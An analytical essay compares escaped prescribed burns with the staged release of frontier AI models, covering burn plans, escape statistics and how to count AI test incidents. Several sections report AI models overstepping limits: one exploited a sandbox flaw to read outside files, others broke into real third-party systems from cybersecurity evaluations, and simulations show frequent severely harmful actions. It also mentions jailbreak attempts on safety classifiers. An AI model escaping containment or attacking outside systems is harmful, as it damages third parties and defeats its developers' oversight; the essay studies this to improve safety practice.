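# What escaped prescribed burns teach about the staged release of dangerous AI capabilities

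## What a prescribed burn is, and what a staged AI release is

A prescribed burn is a fire that land managers light deliberately, in a defined area and under stated conditions, to reduce vegetation or restore an ecosystem. A staged release makes an AI model available in steps, with a decision between one step and the next. In both cases people handle something dangerous because they expect to be worse off without it, and in both cases it sometimes escapes their control. Fire managers have the longer written record of such escapes. When a federal burn in the United States escapes, meaning that its managers formally declare it a wildfire, policy requires a written review. AI developers have staged releases only since about 2019.

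### Why land managers burn, and who decides

Many American forests evolved with fairly frequent, low fires. A century of putting fires out, along with logging and grazing, changed that pattern and left a build-up of dead trees and undergrowth, according to *Fully Following Leading Practices for Agency Reforms Would Strengthen Prescribed Fire Program* (2024), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. In a crowded stand, a fire on the ground can climb through the small trees into the canopy, where it spreads fast and is hard to stop. Burning off the needles, twigs and grass in chosen weather makes that less likely. Such burning does little to large trees, so crews often thin a stand with chainsaws or bulldozers first. Burning has to be repeated because the vegetation grows back. GAO estimates that a treatment lasts about five years in the pine forests of the Southeast and ten or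 more in dry western conifer forests. The US Forest Service alone lights about 4,500 prescribed fires a year, of which about seven escape.

The two main kinds of prescribed burn are broadcast burns and pile burns. In a broadcast burn, the crew lights an area of several acres or more and keeps the fire within a boundary chosen beforehand. In a pile burn, workers gather branches and treetops, often left over from thinning or logging, and burn the heaps. Pile burns can look safer, and the National Wildfire Coordinating Group, which sets common standards for federal, state and tribal fire agencies, gives pile burning in snow as its example of a low-complexity job in its burn standard (NWCG, 2022).

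Neither kind comes with a guarantee, as the chief of the Forest Service conceded in the agency's *National Prescribed Fire Program Review* (2022). The chief added that the alternative was more large, destructive wildfires. NWCG likewise warns planners not to assume that doing nothing is the least risky option.

Two people carry most of the responsibility. The burn boss prepares the plan and runs the fire on site. The forest manager ("agency administrator" in US standards), typically a district ranger or forest supervisor, approves the plan and authorises ignition. On Forest Service land both work for the same agency, so the manager's approval is an internal check by a more senior official.

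### From the plan to the last patrol

Before drafting a burn plan, the Forest Service spends a few months to several years on an environmental analysis, generally with public involvement. The plan has 21 parts. One is the prescription, the range of weather and fuel conditions in which the crew may light the fire. Fuel means any vegetation that can burn. A second burn boss checks the draft, and the forest manager signs it.

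After that signature, the forest manager must also sign an ignition authorisation before anyone can light the fire. NWCG treats this as a separate, later step, ideally taken after the manager and the burn boss have discussed anything that has changed. The authorisation has an expiry date, and if nothing has been lit by then, the burn needs a new one. Meanwhile, the burn boss watches for a burn window, a period in which forecasters expect conditions to stay within the prescription.

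On the day of the burn, the burn boss works through a go/no-go checklist that covers the weather forecast, the state of the fuel, the staff and equipment the plan requires, and a briefing for everyone on site. The required resources include contingency crews and engines, on call in case the fire starts to escape. If the answer to any item is "no", the burn does not go ahead. If ignition takes several days, the burn boss completes a new checklist each day.

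The crew next lights a test fire, a small ignition in a place that resembles the rest of the site and is easy to control. The burn boss compares its flames and smoke with what the plan predicted. Oregon State University Extension's *Prescribed Fire Go/No-Go Checklist* (2022), a draft form, includes a further question for the burn boss at this point, about whether the crew can carry out the burn safely and whether it will meet its objectives. The burn boss signs after answering, so the form contains two decisions, one before the test fire and one after it.

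If the answer is yes, the crew lights the rest, by hand or from the air. They start holding at once, which means keeping the fire inside its boundary. Next comes mop-up, which is putting out and checking whatever still smoulders, and then patrol. The checklist from the Minnesota Department of Natural Resources (DNR) has entries for a night patrol and for day shifts on the days following the burn. Under the national standard, the burn boss remains responsible until the fire is declared out, unless a qualified successor or the local fire organisation formally takes over.

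Each shift should also end with a short, informal review of what the crew set out to do, what happened, and why. After an escape, a review is compulsory. NWCG recommends that an independent team of peers carry it out, comparing the plan with policy and the crew's actions with the plan.

### Frontier models, and why developers test them without safeguards

A frontier model is among the most capable AI models yet built. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has a copy of them can run the model.

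The capabilities that worry developers most are also useful. A model that is good at reading and writing code is also good at finding security flaws in software. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US company Anthropic, could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, according to the *System Card* (2026), the test report published with the model. Attackers want to use that ability to break into computers, and defenders want to use it to patch the flaws first.

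Biology poses a similar problem, so far on a smaller scale. In its June 2026 announcement of two later models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic described a test in which models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a type of virus used to carry gene therapies into cells. Anthropic's models beat specialised protein models without explicit training for the task. The result is promising for medicine, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

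Developers look for such abilities with evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. For many of these tests they remove the safeguards (the filters, monitors and access rules that prevent harmful use), because a filter that blocks a request for attack code also hides whether the model could have written it. The developer needs to know this in case the filter later fails. Anthropic therefore tests a "helpful only" version of its models, which has no safeguards, alongside the version that customers get. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that some outside testers also receive models without harmlessness training.

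### From internal testing to general access

The usual sequence runs from internal testing to limited access to general access. Mythos Preview went through the first two steps. Early signs in training suggested that the model would be very capable, and for the first time Anthropic held a 24-hour review before letting its staff use an early version widely. Staff got access on 24 February 2026. In April the company offered the model to a limited set of partners that maintain important software, for defensive security work only, and decided against a general release. Anthropic noted that its safety policy did not require this restraint.

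The third step came in June, when Anthropic released the successor model in two forms, Fable 5 for the general public and Mythos 5 for a small group of security defenders and infrastructure providers. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers screen requests, and when they detect one about hacking, or about most of biology and chemistry, an older and less capable model answers instead. Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity filters for Mythos 5 users. *Claude Mythos 5.2*, an Anthropic product page, again describes one model in two forms, with the less restricted form reserved for security teams and life scientists who pass the company's vetting.

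The developer mostly makes these decisions alone, though in 2026 the US government began to take part. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reported that Anthropic took both June models offline days after unveiling them, to comply with a federal directive that blocked their use by foreign nationals. Two weeks later the government allowed Mythos 5 back for a small group. OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved, but objected that such a process should not become "the long-term default". An executive order earlier that month had set up a voluntary framework for federal vetting of up to 30 days before public release. The government has thus begun to play something like a forest manager's role, although a forest manager belongs to the organisation that lights the fire and the government is separate from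 the developer.

### Two meanings of "staged release"

People use "staged release" for two practices with different risks. The older one is to release weaker versions of a model first, as OpenAI did in 2019 with GPT-2, a text-generating model. It published a version with 124 million parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) in February, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full version, with 1.5 billion, in November. The pauses gave the company time to notice problems before it released a stronger version. But anyone could keep a copy of the published weights, so OpenAI could not withdraw a version after releasing it.

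Developers now more commonly widen access to one model. The developer keeps the weights on computers it controls and lets a growing number of users send requests. The first few users may already have the model at full strength, and each later step adds people, often with tighter filters. The developer can reverse a step, as Anthropic did when it suspended its June models, but it cannot take back the answers users have already received.

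Fable 5 mixes the two. Everyone gets the new model for most purposes and a weaker one on the dangerous topics. This works as long as the classifiers recognise dangerous requests. Anthropic reported that outside hackers, in more than 1,000 hours of paid attempts, found no universal jailbreak, a general method for getting past the classifiers. However, the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test.

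How much staging adds, under either meaning, depends on how good the other safeguards are. Nobody has evaluations that catch every dangerous ability or filters that never fail. If a developer had both, a cautious first stage would be almost unnecessary.

### Testing is itself an ignition

In a prescribed burn, there is no fire until the burn boss orders ignition, but a frontier model can be dangerous before its release. Its weights exist before then, and so does the version without safeguards, which is the most able to do harm. In tests of hacking skill, the model works on computers inside a sandbox, an environment that should have no way out to other systems. If the sandbox leaks, the model can reach those systems even though nobody has decided to release it.

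An outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. Other incidents in cybersecurity tests had already led the company to reassess the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions. It raised its estimate from "very low" to "low".

So the AI decision most like a go/no-go checklist should come before the first serious test or the first wide internal use. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview was such a decision, meant to gain assurance that the model would not damage the company's own infrastructure. Even so, Anthropic wrote that it found problems in its safety processes after internal use had begun. The equivalent of ignition could be placed even earlier, in training, when models already practise on computer tasks, and it is not obvious how far back to go.

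### How the steps pair up

With ignition moved forward in this way, the two sequences match roughly as follows.

| Step in a prescribed burn | Nearest step for a frontier model |
|---|---|
| Written plan, technical review, approval | Safety policy and risk assessment |
| Ignition authorisation, go/no-go checklist | Decision to allow testing and internal use |
| Test fire | Early evaluations, then access for a few partners |
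| Main ignition | General access |
| Holding | Safeguards and monitoring of use |
| Contingency resources, declaring an escape | Rollback: withdrawing a model or narrowing access |
| Mop-up and patrol | Shutting down test environments, fixing flaws that turn up later |
| Review after an escape | Incident report |

These pairs are proposals, and each needs testing separately, because a lesson from fire carries over only where the cause of the failure is also present in AI. Some parts of a burn plan, such as dealing with smoke, have no clear counterpart in a model release. A release also faces a problem that a burn normally doesn't. Anthropic expects motivated attackers to keep looking for ways around its classifiers, but a burn crew does not normally face an opponent who is trying to carry the fire across the line.

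## How often burns escape, and how the damage is distributed

About one in a thousand of the US Forest Service's prescribed burns escapes. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found 43 escapes in about 50,000 burn projects in the Forest Service's annual summaries for 2012 to 2021, or 0.09 percent. The Forest Service's own average is seven escapes in 4,500 burns a year, or 0.16 percent, nearly twice GAO's rate. *forest service professionals prepare prescribed burn*, a DVIDS article about preparations for a single burn, gives 0.13 percent.

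Most of the gap comes from the number of escapes. GAO's list averages 4.3 a year against the agency's seven, while the two estimates of burns per year (5,000 and 4,500) are close. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because if the true average were seven a year, fewer than one decade in a thousand would have 43 or fewer escapes. Choosing different years from GAO's list does not close the gap either, since no three consecutive years average more than 5.7.

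The remaining explanations are a longer period or a wider definition. The U.S. Forest Service's 2022 review drew on escape reports going back 20 years or more, so the average of seven may include earlier and worse years, or events that the annual summaries left out. This is a guess, because the chief's foreword gives no years or method for its claim that 99.84 percent of burns "go according to plan". That phrase is also generous, since a burn can stay inside its boundary and still scorch the trees it was supposed to protect.

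A reasonable working range is one escape in 640 to 1,160 burns. It may already be out of date, because the Forest Service burned only about half as many acres in 2025 as in 2023 or 2024, according to an NPR analysis cited in OPB's *Trump administration falls behind on wildfire prevention with risky fire season ahead* (2026). If the number of burns fell by the same proportion, seven escapes in a year would now mean a rate of about 0.3 percent.

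### A few fires account for most of the acreage

For each of the 43 escapes, GAO's appendix gives the area that burned outside the planned boundary. Sorted by size, they look like this.

| Acres burned outside the boundary | Escapes | Combined acres | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | 24 | 752 | 0.8% |
| 100 to 999 | 9 | 5,240 | 5.8% |
| 1,000 to 9,999 | 7 | 33,987 | 37.9% |
| 10,000 or more | 3 | 49,640 | 55.4% |

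The 43 escapes ranged in size from a quarter of an acre, in Idaho, to 20,881 acres, in North Carolina. The median is 68 acres, but the mean is 2,084. Together, the escapes burned 89,619 acres outside the burns' boundaries, and the five largest account for 76 percent of that.

In 2022, two escaped burns in New Mexico merged into a fire that burned 341,000 acres and 903 structures, according to Wildfire Today, a news site about wildfires. That is nearly four times the acreage burned by all escapes in the preceding decade. Adding the two burns to GAO's list raises the mean size of an escape from 2,084 acres to about 9,600, but the median only from 68 to 70.

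A distribution is heavy-tailed when very large values are rare but still common enough to dominate the total. In GAO's list, 19 escapes burned more than 100 acres outside the boundary, 10 burned more than 1,000 and three burned more than 10,000. Each tenfold increase in size therefore cuts the number of fires only to about a half or a third. If the drop from 10 fires to three repeated at the next tenfold increase, roughly one escape per decade would pass 100,000 acres. The exponential distribution is a standard model in which large values quickly become improbable. With the same mean, it would put the chance of any one escape passing 100,000 acres at e^−48, which is practically zero. Three fires are thin evidence for extrapolation, but in this case the extrapolation would have been a better guide than the average.

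Average damage per burn over a ten-year record will usually be too low, because most such records don't include a fire of the largest kind. When one occurs, the average jumps. By GAO's figures, escaped fires burned about 1.8 acres for every prescribed burn the Forest Service lit between 2012 and 2021. Adding the New Mexico fire, and assuming the usual 4,500 burns for 2022, raises the average to nearly 8 acres but hardly changes the escape rate.

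One very large fire can also change which burns look dangerous. One of the two burns behind the New Mexico fire was a pile burn, and the reporter Patrick Lohmann noted that a pile burn also started the Cerro Pelado fire near Los Alamos that year. Before those fires, a forest manager reading the list at the end of 2021 could reasonably have concluded that broadcast burns were the ones to worry about, because the 16 pile burns among the 43 escapes account for only 5 percent of the acreage.

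Acreage is a rough measure of harm. The largest escape on the list stayed on Forest Service land, and reviewers reported damage only to natural resources, while an escape in Alabama burned just 14 acres outside its boundary and damaged structures. The size of an escape still matters, since four of the six that damaged structures were among the six largest. The planned size of a burn predicts little about how many acres will burn outside its boundary. The biggest project, a 6,566-acre burn in Oklahoma that its planners rated as highly complex, burned eight acres outside its boundary. A 30-acre pile burn in California, rated low in complexity, burned 715.

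Even the acreage figures are uncertain. GAO reports that the North Schell escape in Nevada burned 9,331 acres outside the boundary, while the *2012 Escaped Prescribed Fire Review Summary* (2023) gives a total of more than 21,000. The planned area was only 600 acres, too small to explain the difference. Using the higher figure would raise the five largest escapes' share of the acreage only slightly, from 76 to about 79 percent.

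### What counts as an escape

Declaring a prescribed burn a wildfire is a management decision, and the reasons for it vary. In 2019 the managers of the Caples burn in California declared it a wildfire because strong winds were coming and they needed more crews than a prescribed burn could get. *Prescribed Fire “Escapes” and Impacts* (2021), a white paper for a California forest task force, describes the results as mostly good for the forest. The same fire is the eighth largest escape in GAO's list, with 3,158 acres burned outside the boundary and damage to natural resources. According to the white paper, the planners had intended to burn much of that extra ground eventually, so both descriptions may be fair.

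The white paper also sorted 13 reviews of California escapes by harm. Seven fires did little damage and stayed on the land of the agency that lit them. Three had moderate effects, such as burnt power lines, and three were severe, destroying homes or burning thousands of acres of private land. The white paper suggests calling the mildest cases "expanded" burns. This would lower the escape rate without making any fire safer, but it would also make the rate more informative.

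A looser definition of escape gives a higher count. In a master's thesis, *Climate Impacts on Escaped Prescribed Fire Occurrence in California and Nevada*, Kolden (2005) found 974 escapes between 1970 and 2002 in federal wildfire records covering most of the two states. That is about 30 a year, seven times GAO's yearly count for the whole country. The two sets of records cover different years and agencies (the National Park Service accounted for 77 percent of California's escapes), but they also seem to cover different kinds of events. In Kolden's records, the most common size was under an acre, and only 3 percent of escapes burned more than 400 hectares (about 1,000 acres), compared with 23 percent in GAO's list.

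Kolden also telephoned 92 federal fire managers in the region, and 52 of them (57 percent) had experienced an escape in the previous 15 years. Fewer than ten of these had been involved in large, destructive escapes. Others had declared an escape because the fire crossed onto private land or, in some cases, because its smoke broke air-quality rules. At an escape rate of 0.16 percent, a manager would have to oversee about 520 burns to have a 57 percent chance of at least one escape. Some managers may have burned that much, but Kolden did not choose them at random, and many were probably remembering events that GAO would not have counted.

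Counts can miss serious cases too. The Lower North Fork escape in 2012 caused deaths, destroyed or damaged 27 homes and did $11.3 million in property damage. It is not on GAO's list, which covers only the Forest Service's own burns. Investigators didn't identify the 2022 Cerro Pelado fire as an escaped burn until 2023, so a count made at the end of 2022 would have left it out.

The count also omits most near misses. When an ember starts a spot fire across the control line and the crew puts it out in ten minutes, managers usually have no reason to declare a wildfire, so they record the burn as a success. Two programs with the same escape rate could differ widely in how often they rely on a crew's quick response. A national count of these spot fires would give better early warning than the count of escapes because there would be many more cases to learn from.

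### Rates without a denominator

Of the 43 escapes in GAO's list, 29 came from burns that the plans rated as moderately complex, 12 from low-complexity burns and two from high-complexity burns. Comparing the risks requires knowing how many burns of each kind the agency carried out, but GAO's breakdown covers only the escapes. If 1,000 of the 50,000 projects had a high rating, two escapes would mean a rate of 0.2 percent, more than twice the overall average. If 10,000 did, the rate would be 0.02 percent, less than a quarter of the average. GAO's finding that drought was present in 18 of the 43 escapes, or 42 percent, has the same limitation. If drought was equally common among the burns that went well, it made no difference to the risk.

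Dividing escapes by burns in California's records gives a misleading rate, because the records include a larger share of the escapes than of the burns that went well. *Temporal and spatial pattern analysis of escaped prescribed fires in California* (Li, Baijnath-Rodino and colleagues, 2025) draws on records of 310 escapes and 4,679 prescribed burns from 1991 to 2020. Those counts give a rate of 6.6 percent, at least forty times the Forest Service's, but Li and colleagues warn against calculating it this way. Public agencies record most of the burns they light, but a farmer who burns a field without trouble often leaves no record. If the farmer's fire escapes and becomes large, it enters the state's wildfire data.

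The distortion is worst on farmland, which had 163 of the escapes but only 531 of the recorded burns. Taken at face value, those counts imply that nearly a third of crop fires escape. Li and colleagues think crop fires are riskier, because private burners face fewer checks and burn near roads and buildings, but one cannot tell from these counts how much riskier they are. Without farmland, the escape rate is still 3.5 percent.

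The list of escapes is also incomplete. It draws mainly on two state databases, with 74 and 239 entries, and only three escapes appear in both. That overlap is too small to treat either database as nearly complete, and the news site Wildfire Today reported at least one escape, near Victorville in 2015, that neither contained. A standard method for estimating the size of a hidden population multiplies the lengths of two lists and divides by the overlap, which gives about 5,900 escapes here. That estimate is unreliable because the method assumes that both lists sample the same kind of event independently. These two probably do not, since one contains mapped fire perimeters and the other contains incident reports.

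Li and colleagues also left three escapes of more than 5,000 acres out of their analysis of burned area by month and season, and plotted them separately, because such large fires would have obscured the seasonal pattern. This was sensible for their purpose, but a study of harm that excluded those fires would lose the most important part of its data.

Missing denominators also make it hard to say how drought affects escapes. Reviews of individual escapes often fault managers for ignoring drought. Kolden tested whether escapes burned more land in dry years by comparing how the years 1982 to 2001 ranked by escaped acreage and by a standard drought index. The correlation could range from −1, if drier years always had more escaped acreage, to 1, if wetter years always did. It was 0.53 in California, where escapes tended to burn more land in wet years, and −0.60 in northeastern Nevada, where they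 tended to burn more in dry years, as the reviews would suggest. Nevada as a whole showed almost no relationship.

Kolden suggests that wet winters in California grow more grass, which an ordinary dry summer then turns into fuel. Managers may also burn more in wet years because conditions seem safe, and more burning brings more escapes even if each burn is no riskier. Kolden could not separate the two explanations, because federal agencies began tracking prescribed burns consistently only in 1998. Although the thesis does not show that drought is harmless, it does suggest that drought is a poor general explanation for escapes in that region.

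### Counting escapes from AI tests

The nearest AI equivalent so far is a count of tests in which a model escaped its test environment and reached other people's computers. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search through 141,006 evaluation runs, each one attempt by a model at one test. The company included runs in which the model could have obtained internet access. It found six in which a model broke into real systems, or about one in 23,500 (0.004 percent). That is about a twentieth of the lower Forest Service rate.

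While assembling records for an outside investigator in August, Anthropic found a set of transcripts (logs of what a model wrote and did) that its first search had missed. They contained another incident, from January, which brought the total to four incidents and seven runs. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. A Claude model reviewed those and found the four known incidents but no others of similar or worse severity.

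Seven in 481 million is about one in 69 million. The apparent rate had fallen by a factor of nearly 3,000 in a few weeks, although no test had become safer. The larger search included many evaluations unrelated to hacking, along with training tasks and the logs of helper models, so it added a huge number of cases in which a break-in was never likely. The search was a good way to look for missed incidents but is of very little use for estimating the rate. The most useful denominator would be the number of hacking tests that ran with an open route to the internet, but neither of Anthropic's totals is limited to those tests.

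The numerator has the same weaknesses as a count of escaped burns. It excludes events that fell short of "similar or worse severity", and the search could find only what left a recognisable trace in a transcript. The search did recover all four known incidents, which is reassuring, but Anthropic already knew what those looked like.

### Why the runs are not independent

Treating the 141,006 runs as independent trials would be a more serious mistake than choosing the wrong total, because the incidents had causes in common. The same outside partner built all the evaluations involved in the four incidents, and in each a misconfiguration left internet access open. Four of the seven runs were attempts at the same exercise, and in all four the model attacked the same company. Once internet access was open, a break-in was no longer a remote possibility. In Anthropic's later simulation of the most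 serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time.

Suppose, for illustration, that one test environment in a hundred has a leak, and that a model in a leaky environment escapes in 30 percent of runs. The average escape rate is then 0.3 percent per run. If a developer does 100 runs, each in its own environment, the chance of at least one escape is 26 percent. If all 100 runs share one environment, the chance is only 1 percent, but a leak would lead to about 30 escapes. A developer using one shared environment will therefore nearly always see no escapes, whether or not the next environment leaks.

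Survey statisticians use a formula to adjust for correlated results. If n runs come in groups of m, and ρ (between 0 and 1) measures how strongly results within a group are correlated, the runs carry about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent runs. With ρ at 0.5, a thousand runs split evenly across ten environments carry about as much information as 20 independent runs.

Neighbouring burns can share a drought, a crew or a mistaken forecast, so burns are not fully independent either. If escapes were independent and came at a steady rate, the variance of GAO's yearly counts would be close to their mean of 4.3. It is 7.6, with eight escapes in 2018 and one in 2019. Chance alone would produce a spread that wide about one time in fourteen, so the evidence for clustering is weak. Still, 50,000 projects on different pieces of land are much closer to independent trials than thousands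 of runs on copies of the same software.

### How much a clean record proves

Most AI developers have too few releases to calculate a failure rate, and may have no known failures. A record without failures can still be used to put an upper bound on the failure rate. If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. This is a 95 percent upper bound, since any higher failure rate would have produced a clean record less than one time in twenty. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

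After 30 releases without a failure, the rule of three gives a 95 percent upper confidence limit of 10 percent on the failure rate, and the exact calculation gives 9.5 percent. A developer with that record therefore cannot rule out a failure rate of almost one release in ten. If the true rate were 5 percent, there would still be about a one in five chance of 30 releases without a failure.

A developer would need about 1,870 releases in a row without a failure to show that its failure rate was below 0.16 percent, the higher of the two Forest Service figures. At one release a month, that would take 156 years. Showing that the rate was below the lower figure, 0.09 percent, would take about 3,300 releases. No developer will reach these numbers, so any claim that AI releases are as reliable as prescribed burns has to rest on other evidence, such as direct tests of whether the boundary holds.

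Developers could count test runs instead, and they have hundreds of thousands of them, but the rule needs independent trials. If 100,000 clean runs took place in 30 environments, and a leak would affect every run in its environment, then n is closer to 30 than to 100,000. The rule also assumes that p stays the same, but each new model differs from the last and is usually more capable. Finally, the rule limits only how often failures happen, not how much damage they do. The Forest Service's escape rate was about one in a thousand both before and after the New Mexico fire.

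## The written plan: permitted conditions, complexity ratings and go/no-go checks

A good overall record is weak evidence that a particular burn is safe, so managers use a written plan to judge each one. Five federal land agencies follow the same standard for these plans, PMS 484. It sets minimum requirements, and an agency can add stricter ones. The current edition, from May 2022, replaced one from July 2017 (NWCG, 2022).

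The plan is a legal document that the crew has to follow. Planners must address all 21 of its elements, even if only to mark one as not applicable.

| Elements | Contents |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | Signatures; ignition authorisation and go/no-go checklist; complexity rating |
| 4–6 | Site and vegetation; objectives; funding |
| 7–9 | Prescription; schedule; preparation work and weather forecasts |
| 10–13 | Briefing; crew and equipment; communications; safety and medical arrangements |
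| 14–16 | Test fire; ignition; holding |
| 17–18 | Contingency plan; who can declare a wildfire, and what happens next |
| 19–21 | Smoke; monitoring; work after the burn |

Planners use the plan's description of the vegetation to predict the flames, then use that prediction to set the weather limits and crew size. A mistake in the description therefore spreads through the rest of the plan.

A second burn boss, the technical reviewer, checks the draft and must have experience at the level the burn requires. Reviewers often work in the same office as the preparer, so NWCG recommends that each office send at least one of its harder plans elsewhere for review every year.

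### The prescription

The prescription defines suitable weather in numbers. The planner sets an upper and a lower limit for each factor that matters, because a fire that burns too weakly won't achieve its purpose. For example, the USDA Forest Service's *Gallinas-Las Dispensas Prescribed Fire Declared Wildfire Review* (2022) lists the limits for Las Dispensas, one of the two burns that merged into the 2022 New Mexico fire. The plan allowed broadcast burning at temperatures of 30 to 80°F, relative humidity of 12 to 60 percent, winds of up to 25 miles per hour, and a moisture content of 5 to 12 percent in the finest dead fuel.

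Separate limits on temperature, humidity and wind can allow a dangerous combination. A day at 80°F with 12 percent humidity and a 25 mph wind would be within each of those ranges but would produce a much fiercer fire than a day with only one factor at its limit. NWCG warns that in many cases burning with every factor at its extreme would be out of prescription. It suggests a table showing the expected fire behaviour for different combinations of weather and fuel. Without one, the burn boss has to work out on the day which combinations are too risky.

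Burn bosses often underestimate the danger near the upper limits, according to the U.S. Forest Service. Some start early in the day to stay clear of those limits, and then the weather reaches them sooner than expected.

The flame predictions come from computer models, which need a description of what will burn. Planners usually choose from a set of standard vegetation types called fuel models, such as grass, shrubs or timber litter. They also have to consider the fuel outside the boundary, because a spot fire would burn there. NWCG lists failing to do this as a common factor in escapes.

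### What the complexity rating decides

Planners also rate each burn's complexity as low, moderate or high, based on what the fire could damage, how likely that damage is, and how hard it would be to prevent. The method comes from NWCG's *Prescribed Fire Complexity Rating System Guide, PMS 424* (2017), which is still the current edition.

A burn's complexity rating determines who can run it. A high-complexity burn needs a burn boss with the top qualification (Type 1), a moderate one needs at least a Type 2, and a Type 3 can run only low-complexity burns. Only a Type 1 burn boss can review a high-complexity plan. The rating also affects how many people the plan requires and what precautions they take.

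NWCG describes the final worksheet as a subjective assessment by experienced burn bosses. They rate the risks near the start of planning and again near the end, after adding precautions. If a high risk remains, they have to explain it.

The second rating lets planners count precautions that don't work or don't exist. At Las Dispensas, planners lowered the logistics risk from high to moderate without listing any new measure to reduce it. They had also noted that crews would need portable water tanks, but left them out of the plan. As a result, the USDA Forest Service reviewers wrote, the analysis indicated to the forest manager that the risks had fallen "when in fact that was not the case".

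Underrating a burn's complexity has been a common theme in escapes for at least 20 years, according to the U.S. Forest Service. One likely reason is that a lower rating makes a burn easier to staff. The agency's 2022 reforms may have strengthened that incentive by adding duties for burns with higher ratings. For example, the forest manager must now be on the forest for every high-complexity burn and visit the fire line.

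### The ignition authorisation

Before signing the ignition authorisation, the forest manager goes through eight points from the NWCG (2021) plan template with the burn boss or the local fire chief. They discuss whether anything has changed since approval, such as a drought, an insect outbreak or new houses nearby. They also discuss whether the preparation is complete, whether the crew can meet the plan's conditions, who needs to know about the burn, and whether other fires could draw crews away. Finally, the manager explains when to call if the crew needs its contingency resources, and what to expect if someone has to declare a wildfire.

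The manager then authorises ignition between two dates. The national standard doesn't limit how far apart these can be. A longer period lets the crew use a good day even if the manager is away, but the answers to the eight questions may be older by the day of the burn. Under the template, the burn boss should report any change, which works only if the burn boss notices it.

### The go/no-go checklist

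On the day, the burn boss starts with a preliminary question: have conditions in or near the burn area changed in a way that the prescription did not allow for? If so, work stops until someone has reviewed the plan and either amended it or decided that it needs no amendment. The burn boss then answers nine questions, which in shortened form are:

1. Does the crew have every permit and clearance?
2. Has someone made all the required notifications?
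3. Has the crew completed or dealt with all the preparation work in the plan?
4. Does the burn boss have the current and forecast fire weather, and is it favourable?
5. Are conditions within every limit of the prescription?
6. Does the burn meet all the smoke requirements?
7. Are all the planned people and equipment on site and ready to work?
8. Has someone checked that today's contingency resources are available?
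9. Does everyone know the objectives, their own job, the hazards, the escape routes and the safety zones?

A single "no" rules out even the test fire, because the plan is meant to be safe only when all its conditions are met. Good weather doesn't make up for a broken-down engine, because the planners already assumed good weather when they decided how many engines the burn needed. A scoring system that let strong answers offset weak ones would count the good weather twice.

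The rule also limits what a burn boss can do under pressure. If the plan calls for three engines and only two arrive, the burn boss can wait or ask for an amendment, which the forest manager must sign before ignition. NWCG allows planners some flexibility. They can, for example, specify how much fire line a crew must be able to dig per hour instead of naming the crew, so that an equivalent crew can step in without an amendment.

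The checklist still depends on judgement. The form doesn't define "favourable" weather, and the burn boss can answer "yes" to the question about preparation if someone has "addressed" the work without finishing it. One person also answers all the questions. NWCG therefore advises burn bosses to hear from the people in charge of ignition, holding and safety before saying "go".

### Plans that followed the rules and still failed

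GAO read the Forest Service's reviews of its 43 escapes and found several kinds of planning failure. Some plans listed the wrong vegetation or didn't account enough for drought. Others underrated the burn's complexity and so called for too few people, or lacked instructions for the crew if the fire began to escape.

The Las Dispensas plan had several of these faults. Crews had thinned the forest in 2008, which let more grass grow, and grass burns faster than the fuels in the plan. The planners left the grass out of their 2019 fire modelling. They also concluded that crews would need to build more than 22.8 chains of fire line an hour (a chain is 66 feet) to stop an escape. A more suitable calculation, which allows for working along both sides of the fire, gave at least 48 chains an hour under the most optimistic assumptions. The standard did not require that calculation, and the technical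 reviewer asked for no changes.

The forest manager approved the plan in January 2020 and again in October 2021. The second approval did not correct the plan, which still left out the grass when the manager authorised ignition for the whole of April 2022. Because the plan had been wrong from the beginning, more frequent approvals would not have been enough unless somebody compared it with the vegetation on the ground.

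After the escape, the USDA Forest Service reviewers checked the plan against policy. They found that every element they listed was consistent with policy, but judged that six of them had contributed to the escape. This probably means a planner could meet the requirements by filling in each element, even if the contents were wrong.

Other plans failed because someone changed one part without considering the rest. In one case GAO examined, managers moved the ignition site from the bottom of a hill to the top to avoid a logging operation. Strong winds may then have carried embers down the slope into unburned vegetation. In another case, planners relied on rock, snow and other natural barriers to contain the fire. The barriers worked, but the fire burned for weeks and its smoke became a concern for a nearby community. The slopes were too steep for crews to put the fire out safely on foot, so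 managers declared it a wildfire to get aircraft.

### What changed in 2022

The Forest Service paused all its burning in May 2022 and tightened the rules before starting again. A reviewer and a forest manager must now recheck each existing plan against current conditions before anyone uses it. The most important change to the authorisation is that it now covers a single 24-hour period, so a burn that takes three days to light needs three authorisations. Managers could previously authorise a burn for long periods, sometimes up to a year, according to GAO.

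The authorisation also has a new entry on drought, in which managers must record a drought measure suited to their region. Both the authorisation and the checklist in the national form already gave drought as an example of a change to discuss, so the New Mexico managers had a reminder. The new entry makes drought harder to overlook, but no particular reading rules out a burn. For fires that burn over a long period, NWCG suggests setting a drought threshold for each site. A single national threshold would be hard to justify, because Kolden found opposite relationships between drought and escaped acreage in California and northeastern Nevada.

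The checklist now includes a question about the crew's experience and fatigue, and about any pressure to meet targets or finish important work. Burn bosses must confirm that they have considered these factors and acted on any concerns, so a "yes" does not mean that the crew is rested. The question is awkward for a burn boss to answer alone, since the burn boss may feel the most pressure. Forest Service officials told GAO that they had always relied on fire staff to weigh these factors, and that the question helps make sure they do.

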